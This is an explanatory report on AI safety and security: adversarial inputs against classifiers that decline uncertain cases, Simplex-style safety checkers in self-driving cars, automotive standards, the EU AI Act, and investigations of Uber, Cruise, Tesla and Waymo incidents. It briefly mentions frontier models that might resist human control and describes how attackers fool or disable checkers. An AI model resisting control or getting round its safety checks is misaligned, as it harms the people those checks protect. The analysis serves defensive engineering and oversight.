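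The calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, because it assumes that the system receives the same mix of inputs as in testing. An input that makes the system unsure doesn't help the attacker, since a doctor would then look at it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes the attacker's goal as making the system "accept and incorrectly classify" an input. So the attacker looks for cases like the 20 that got through, or makes new ones. If he adds 100 inputs on which the system is confident and wrong, its error rate on those inputs is 100%, and its overall error rate is 1.25% (120 errors in 9,600 decisions), which is higher than before it could decline cases.

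The designers can raise the threshold so that the system declines more often, but it will then also decline more of the ordinary scans that it would have read correctly. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves, for the classification problems it models, that this trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to attack exists whatever method the designers use to choose which inputs to decline.

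### A checker that can overrule the AI

A car in traffic can't wait for a second opinion, and the detector and the confidence score both depend on the model that may be failing. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a different approach called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine while a simple program monitors the machine's state. If the machine gets close to danger, the program switches control to a backup that engineers have verified.

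Sha is also one of the researchers behind a version for self-driving cars, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe in enough detail to follow. Neural networks plan the route and drive. Beside them, a much simpler program reads the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and uses geometry to find obstacles. It doesn't try to say what an obstacle is. Engineers can prove that it will detect anything of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

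$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, it would be sure to find an object half a metre tall at 40 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 79 kilometres an hour if it brakes at once, so the formula also sets a top speed.

The checker compares each planned action with what the lidar shows. If the plan would take the car into an obstacle that the neural network missed, the checker sends the obstacle's position back to the planner and requests another plan. If the second plan passes, the car follows it; otherwise the checker brakes. An earlier design stopped the car without requesting another plan, even for something parked in the next lane.

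The checker also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Engineers normally keep such unproven information out of a safety checker. Bansal and colleagues show that a checker can use it under stated conditions, because the lane and obstacle detectors do not depend on each other. Their design prohibits the checker from using the output of a neural network that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that network could cause errors in both the checker and the obstacle detector.

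Their guarantee applies only if the sensors work, the lane detector is right, and obstacles are standing still or moving away. It does not cover a child running into the road from the side. They ran their main simulations in clear daylight with parked obstacles and no other traffic.

Engineers are also copying this arrangement outside driving. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models that advise on running industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and a separate evaluator decides whether it is admissible and records the first check it fails. ADMITBench is only a test, so it can't block an action in a real plant. *GURU* (2026), a design for mission-critical engineering and operations, similarly puts a rules engine between learned agents and validated software.

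A second opinion is worth most when it goes wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 1 dangerous case in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same case is

$$P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}).$$

Suppose two systems, A and B, each miss 1 in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case 1 time in a million. But if both are less accurate in fog, and B therefore misses a fifth of the cases that A misses, both miss 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times as many. Adding a second copy of the same software hardly helps. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power stations, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and the usual defence is to use different designs.

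It is also hard to find out whether two checkers' errors are independent. To be 95% sure that both checkers miss the same dangerous case no more than once in a million cases, a company would need to test them on about three million such cases without a single joint miss.

Testing two checkers on randomly drawn cases shows little about how they would perform against an attacker, who looks for a weakness they share. If the attacker finds one, both will almost certainly miss the attacker's input. Using two very different checkers makes such a weakness harder to find. But in the design by Bansal and colleagues, the neural network and the checker both use the lidar, so someone able to deceive that sensor, as researchers have done in experiments, could affect both at once.

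*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between guarding against failure and guarding against attack with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check whether the message has changed. With a typical 32-bit checksum, random damage goes unnoticed about once in four billion times. But someone who alters the message on purpose and knows the formula can always compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

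### A safe fallback

A checker can overrule the AI only if a safer action is available. The proof by Bansal and colleagues requires that the car start in a state where a safe action exists, and that each safe action lead to another such state. A car going 130 kilometres an hour with an obstacle 40 metres ahead has no safe action left, so the checker has to limit its speed earlier.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street but a poor one on a level crossing, and a surgical robot may not be able to stop safely halfway through a cut. Handing control to a driver takes time and only works if the driver is paying attention. The fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, as became clear in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

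### Three standards for one car

Car makers divide this work among three international standards, according to the cause of the harm.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily someone could control it. Together, these ratings place the hazard at one of four levels, from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. A driverless car has nobody to take control, so engineers can't justify a lower rating by assuming a skilful driver.

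ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs even though nothing is broken. For example, a car may fail to recognise an overturned lorry even when its camera works and its software runs as written. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The hardest to deal with are the hazardous situations that engineers do not know about, which are much like Dietterich's unknown unknowns. Engineers look for them by testing cars and monitoring them in use. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse.

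ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cyberattacks. Engineers identify what an attacker might want to reach, trace the paths to it, and rate both the damage an attack would do and its difficulty, which includes the time, skill and equipment required. Rating difficulty partly compensates for the missing probability in the break-even calculation, since a security engineer can at least judge how hard an attack would be.

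| Standard | Cause of harm | Why a car might enter a closed lane | What engineers rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault | A damaged circuit cuts off the camera | Severity, exposure, controllability |
| ISO 21448 | A limitation or foreseeable misuse, with no fault | The software doesn't recognise the cones | Known and unknown hazardous situations |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A cyberattack | An intruder alters the car's map | Damage and difficulty of attack |

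The first two standards cover algorithmic failure, and the third covers attacks on the system. At the end of 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. All four largely leave out deliberate misuse of a car that works properly, such as a customer loading it with explosives and sending it to an address.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these methods for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software, credit-scoring software, and the safety components of some products. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

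The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the duties on robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause a mistake. That paragraph is therefore not aimed mainly at customers who misuse a system they are entitled to use, though Article 9 may cover such misuse if it was foreseeable.

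Researchers tend to use the terms "natural robustness" and "adversarial robustness" for what the EU AI Act calls "robustness" and "cybersecurity". The Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" gives engineers no number to test against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in the provisions and argues that the coming technical standards should bridge the gap between legal terms and machine learning research.

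The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply to standalone systems on 2 August 2026, but standards and guidance were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities, according to the law firm CMS. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to another firm, Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date otherwise remained 2 August 2026.

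The law firm Paul Weiss advises that a product's AI system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. The firm lists vehicles among the products that the Act's high-risk duties will cover from 2028. But Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of those duties and leaves it to later vehicle rules to take them into account. Car makers already have to comply with a United Nations regulation on cybersecurity, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

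The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attack, reduce large-scale risks and secure them. Companies that sell hiring software, by contrast, have until December 2027 to guard against its failures.

### Where safety and security help each other, and where they conflict

Some measures protect against both accidents and attackers. A speed limit that the AI can't change reduces the damage whether a bug or an intruder causes the acceleration. Designing the main system and its checker differently makes shared bugs less likely and gives an attacker more to defeat. Lin and colleagues add that safety can depend on security, because an attacker may target the safety mechanism itself. Proof that the checker works offers no protection if an attacker can switch it off.

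Safeguards against failure can also make attacks easier. An attacker can block a road by raising a driverless car's uncertainty until it stops, and the more readily the car falls back to stopping, the easier this becomes. A company may want a command that halts its whole fleet at once after it finds a dangerous bug, but an intruder who gains access to that command can use it too. In the break-even calculation, a remote stop can lower the failure rate $r$ while raising $N$, the number of cars that one attack reaches.

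Software updates cause a similar problem. A security team wants to fix a vulnerability within days, while a safety team wants to repeat its tests first, because any change to the braking software might introduce a new fault. With several different designs, the teams have more to test and update.

Lin and colleagues describe two more trade-offs. Engineers and investigators need to see how a system works to find its errors, but the same information can help an attacker find its weaknesses. Training a model on deceptive inputs can make it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. A bank that fraudsters test every day would probably accept that loss of accuracy, but a hospital that expects few attacks may not.

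### How the work is divided in 2026

Vehicle engineers addressed failure before attack. ISO published its standard on vehicle faults ten years before its standard on vehicle cyberattacks. The companies that develop the largest AI models have mostly addressed malicious misuse first in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities in a new model that would require stronger safeguards before release.

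The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level for weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aimed at people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and at anyone trying to steal the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds for weapons and cyberattack, and its September 2025 version covers models that might resist human control. Such resistance would be an algorithmic failure, as would some dangers of self-improving AI, so not every threshold concerns misuse.

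Developers test AI models for false answers and publish some of the results, but their safety frameworks don't usually make a model's release depend on those results. A chatbot that invents a drug dose could kill a patient, for example, but that error doesn't fall under any of the three risk categories OpenAI tracks.

One reason for the difference is that engineers know what a car will be used for and can list what might go wrong on a road. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to sort patients in an emergency room, so it is easier to ask what a determined wrongdoer could do with the model than to list every way it could fail an honest user. This leaves much of the work of guarding against failure to the hospital or software company that builds the model into a product, and they may know little about how it was trained.

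Many AI developers use a safeguard like the car's, a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block the main model. The car's checker mostly handles accidental errors, while a filter against weapons requests has to stop people who are trying to get past it. Its developers therefore have even less reason to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the miss rates of the model and the filter, which is valid only if the two fail independently.

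The British government made the shift in emphasis explicit in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the time of the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

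The new name was partly a matter of vocabulary. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 used "safety" to include preventing malicious use, whereas they would keep that word for unintended harm and use "security" for deliberate harm. The institute had already tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks under its old name. With the new name, the government left out bias in everyday software, but the institute has continued to study loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend.

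## What investigations of self-driving car incidents found

A self-driving car records what its sensors pick up and what its software does in response, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash to within a tenth of a second. But the evidence is uneven across companies. A federal agency finished its study of the 2018 Uber crash. Most of the public detail about the 2023 Cruise crash comes from reports that Cruise paid for. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened inquiries into Tesla and Waymo in 2026 and has not yet published a final account of the causes.

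### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The report includes the data the car recorded as it approached her.

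| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Staying still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
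| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its label for her and each time discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. So it didn't predict that she would keep walking across the road, as she had been doing for several seconds.

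The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way and trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the woman, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such cases, the software delayed its response for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the software could not prevent the crash, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make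 a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the pause would not have been enough by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could grow by at most 5 metres per second squared in each second. Under that limit, a car that starts braking from zero loses

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second}$$

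in 1.2 seconds, or about 8 miles an hour. It would still have been doing about 35 when it reached her. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have taken off about 16 miles an hour in the same time. That would have made the impact less severe, and might have given her time to get clear, but the car had already wasted more than four seconds.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. This was roughly the kind of separate check that engineers recommend, but Uber's conversion disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit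 her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system may have avoided fewer collisions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that the car detected the victim early enough needs qualification. Uber's software detected an object early enough, but it didn't identify the danger until the car's automatic braking, which Uber had limited, could no longer prevent the crash.

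### The operator's phone

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software was changing its labels.

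The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In a test at the same hour four days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for, so 637 feet is a generous estimate of how far away an ordinary driver would have noticed them at 45 miles an hour. But even half that distance would have left almost five seconds.

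The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, when drugs may have impaired her judgment.

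Watching a show at the wheel broke Uber's rules, but this misuse was foreseeable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, although it checked the in-car video only occasionally. In autumn 2017 it stopped putting a second employee in each test car, partly to run more cars. The woman at the wheel had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk of complacency nor taken effective steps against it.

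After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is only modest evidence that the fix worked, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour.

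### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

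In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Carnegie Mellon University safety researcher Koopman (2024), combined the two reports' timelines and came to harsher conclusions.

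The car tracked the woman for more than half a minute before hitting her. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because it predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She then stopped in front of the oncoming Nissan. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's way. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software could track her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and the car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before reaching her.

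Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman infers that stopping in time was physically possible. He is right, although the software would have had to react the instant she landed. Exponent's first conclusion is harder to accept, because the Nissan hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Slowing down then would have given the Cruise car far more room.

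Nobody disputes that the car should have stayed where it was after the first stop. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been some impact and would have investigated before driving on. The car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and Exponent traced the reasons step by step.

In the recall notice on NHTSA's website, Cruise explained that after a collision its cars would often pull over out of traffic but would sometimes stay put, depending on what they had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software used tracking data from just before the collision to work out where the impact was. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for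 the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane.

The car was in the outermost lane and could have stopped there. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop and drove on, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. One wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the difference in wheel speeds triggered a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for as much as 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was there, although one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

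Remote staff in Arizona could not have prevented this. They connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should at least need their approval before it moves again. The pull-over was meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but he points out that the term only means a stable stop. It doesn't guarantee that stopping there, or driving there, is the least dangerous choice.

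Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map error, the car behaved as designed, but the design handled the situation badly. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, which a check for broken parts would not have found. Cruise changed the software in a recall of 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

### What Cruise left out

According to NHTSA's legal agreement with Cruise, the written report that the company sent the agency the day after the crash omitted the dragging, although Cruise had already given the agency the full video. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Company leaders had focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

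Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in several meetings. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead anyone. This finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described a hit-and-run by a human driver but omitted the robotaxi's most serious error.

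### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, when it also introduced software to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then began an engineering analysis, which it must carry out before it can seek a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the new stage covers 3.2 million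 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and that investigators are checking whether six more crashes should be counted with the nine.

The agency is concerned that glare, dust or something else in the air degraded the cameras' view and the software didn't notice, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In crashes that investigators found by reviewing Tesla's answers, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the warning software judges visibility from the same cameras, low sun could cause both it and the driving software to fail, leaving the driver as the only independent check.

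An attentive driver can see a dust cloud without an alert. The alert matters most to a driver who has stopped paying attention, who also needs the most time to look up, understand the situation and brake. NHTSA's summary describes the software but not what the drivers were doing, so some of these crashes may also involve foreseeable misuse, as the agency had found with Autopilot.

Tesla's attempts to fix the problem are also discouraging. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals had eliminated the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The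 agency plans to test how well the updated system works. It has not found that the cars are defective.

### Waymo's school buses, closed lanes and hidden police officer

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed down or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which the car set off while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo issued a recall for more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in November.

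In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

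Neither claim shows how well the repair worked. A larger number of violations after the update shows that it didn't eliminate the fault, but the rate could still have fallen if the cars met many more school buses in that time or if schools watched more closely. Waymo's eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a car can commit a violation without getting a citation.

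Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Five months after the recall, California imposed its freeway ban, and Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide.

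On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. It isn't clear whether the June repair failed or whether the cars later encountered a kind of closure it did not cover. The difference matters to engineers because a repair that fails calls for different work from one that is too narrow.

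A second recall filed on the same day followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car was obeying the officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally understand that an officer who is briefly hidden from view is still directing traffic. Waymo said it had completed an update on 6 November to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic.

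Because the cars had no driver, people outside them had to correct their failures. School officials documented the bus violations, and a state regulator stopped the freeway driving. Such interventions can prevent later incidents but come too late to stop one already happening. Federal investigators are still examining a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school.

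### Known hazards and lost objects

Only the Cruise crash involved a situation that most drivers will never face. Cruise employees considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a person whom another vehicle had just thrown through the air, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". The other incidents involved ordinary hazards: people crossing roads away from crosswalks, low sun, and children getting off school buses. The software was not prepared for these hazards or handled them badly, but engineers could have listed them before the first car drove.

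This strengthens the argument that builders can reduce the risk of failure. Hazard analysis can't list every strange event, but it can include pedestrians in the middle of a block, especially when the company's test drivers meet them all the time.

In several of the incidents, the car had already detected the relevant person or vehicle. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions, Cruise's lost a woman it had been tracking for half a minute, Tesla's sometimes lost the vehicle ahead, and Waymo's had been following a police officer's directions. More sensors alone would not fix this, because the software also needs to treat a person or vehicle as still present until it has good evidence that they have gone.

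Under that rule, the car would also brake for things that are no longer there. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car meets 10,000 doubtful objects for every real emergency. If it wrongly brakes for 1% of them, it makes 100 needless stops for each necessary one, and some of those stops may cause rear-end crashes. Uber's engineers added their one-second pause to prevent such false alarms. Their concern was reasonable, but they relied on an operator whom the company rarely checked.

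Human backup failed for different reasons in the Uber and Cruise incidents. The Uber operator had about five seconds to react but wasn't looking. Cruise's remote staff were paying attention, but the car moved before they could intervene. A company can reduce inattention by monitoring operators, but it can give remote staff time to intervene only by making the car wait, which may leave it stopped in the middle of traffic.

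### Why a few crashes can't give a failure rate

Like the failures that Raji and colleagues collected, these cases came to attention because something had gone wrong, so a rate based on one of them can be very misleading. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Dividing the one death by that distance gives a misleadingly high rate, because it leaves out every other route, and anyone would choose this route only because the death occurred there.

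According to Quinn Emanuel, the crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise cars. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* reported Cruise's estimate that a similar incident would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single event in five million miles can't confirm that estimate, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with any rate from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

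Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The true number of crashes among the more than two million cars could therefore be higher than the nine known.

These cases are also a poor basis for comparing failure with deliberate wrongdoing, because accident investigators and defect inspectors mostly look for faults. Uber's own log of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, from September 2016 to March 2018, does include some deliberate harm. In two of them a passing pedestrian vandalised the test car, while in 33 another vehicle struck it.

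Waymo says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Testing this claim requires crash counts and mileage. It may be true despite the recalls, because a fleet can injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still have a fault that makes its cars drive past stopped school buses.

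## How often self-driving cars, rescue robots and medical systems fail in use

Waymo publishes crash counts and mileage for its driverless cars. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports that the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

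### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 0.01 in the first row comes from very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%, so its cars must have had 3 and human drivers would have had about 58.

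A fleet that has had three crashes may have been lucky or unlucky, so its long-run average over the same distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes at 95% confidence, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the top of that range is about 85% below the human benchmark, so the gap is much too large to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. In the break-even example, this uncertainty alone would put the threshold for the safer fleet anywhere between about 0.2% and 3% a year.

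Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was to blame. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the total includes that crash. The table therefore doesn't measure algorithmic failure, but it does show that Waymo's software caused at most three serious crashes. The table also leaves out errors that hurt nobody.

The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these 88 make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The gain may be smaller for rear-end crashes because a robotaxi can avoid entering an intersection at the wrong moment but can do less about an inattentive driver behind it, although Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

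### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a benchmark for human drivers by dividing the crashes in state police records by estimates of how many miles people drive. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They also match the benchmark to the places where the robotaxis work, because human crash rates vary so much between cities. The benchmark for serious injuries is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so robotaxis that drove as well as the average San Franciscan would look dangerous if compared with the Phoenix benchmark. Within each city, the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

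Waymo's researchers also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars have each driven 100 miles when they collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the national rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's result doesn't depend on this choice, because its serious-crash rate would still be only about a tenth of the benchmark if the benchmark were halved.

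NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes that cause an injury are never reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo's researchers divide the human benchmark for "any reported injury" by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%, from about 2.6 to 3.8. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The researchers don't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

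The way serious injuries are counted could favour Waymo. A human driver's crash counts if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. For a Waymo crash to count, the company must also have listed the injury as serious or fatal in its initial report to NHTSA, because it requests police reports only for those crashes. If Waymo first listed an injury as moderate and the police recorded it as incapacitating, the crash wouldn't count. When Waymo can't get a police report before publication, it marks the severity as unknown. The total is only three serious crashes, so a few such cases would change the percentage noticeably, but they wouldn't reverse the result. Five more would make eight crashes instead of 58, which is still 86% fewer.

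### Roads and drivers outside the comparison

The results exclude freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. This gap matters because Waymo has had to recall its robotaxis after several drove into freeway construction zones. The results also don't cover driving in heavy snow, which is rare in the five areas.

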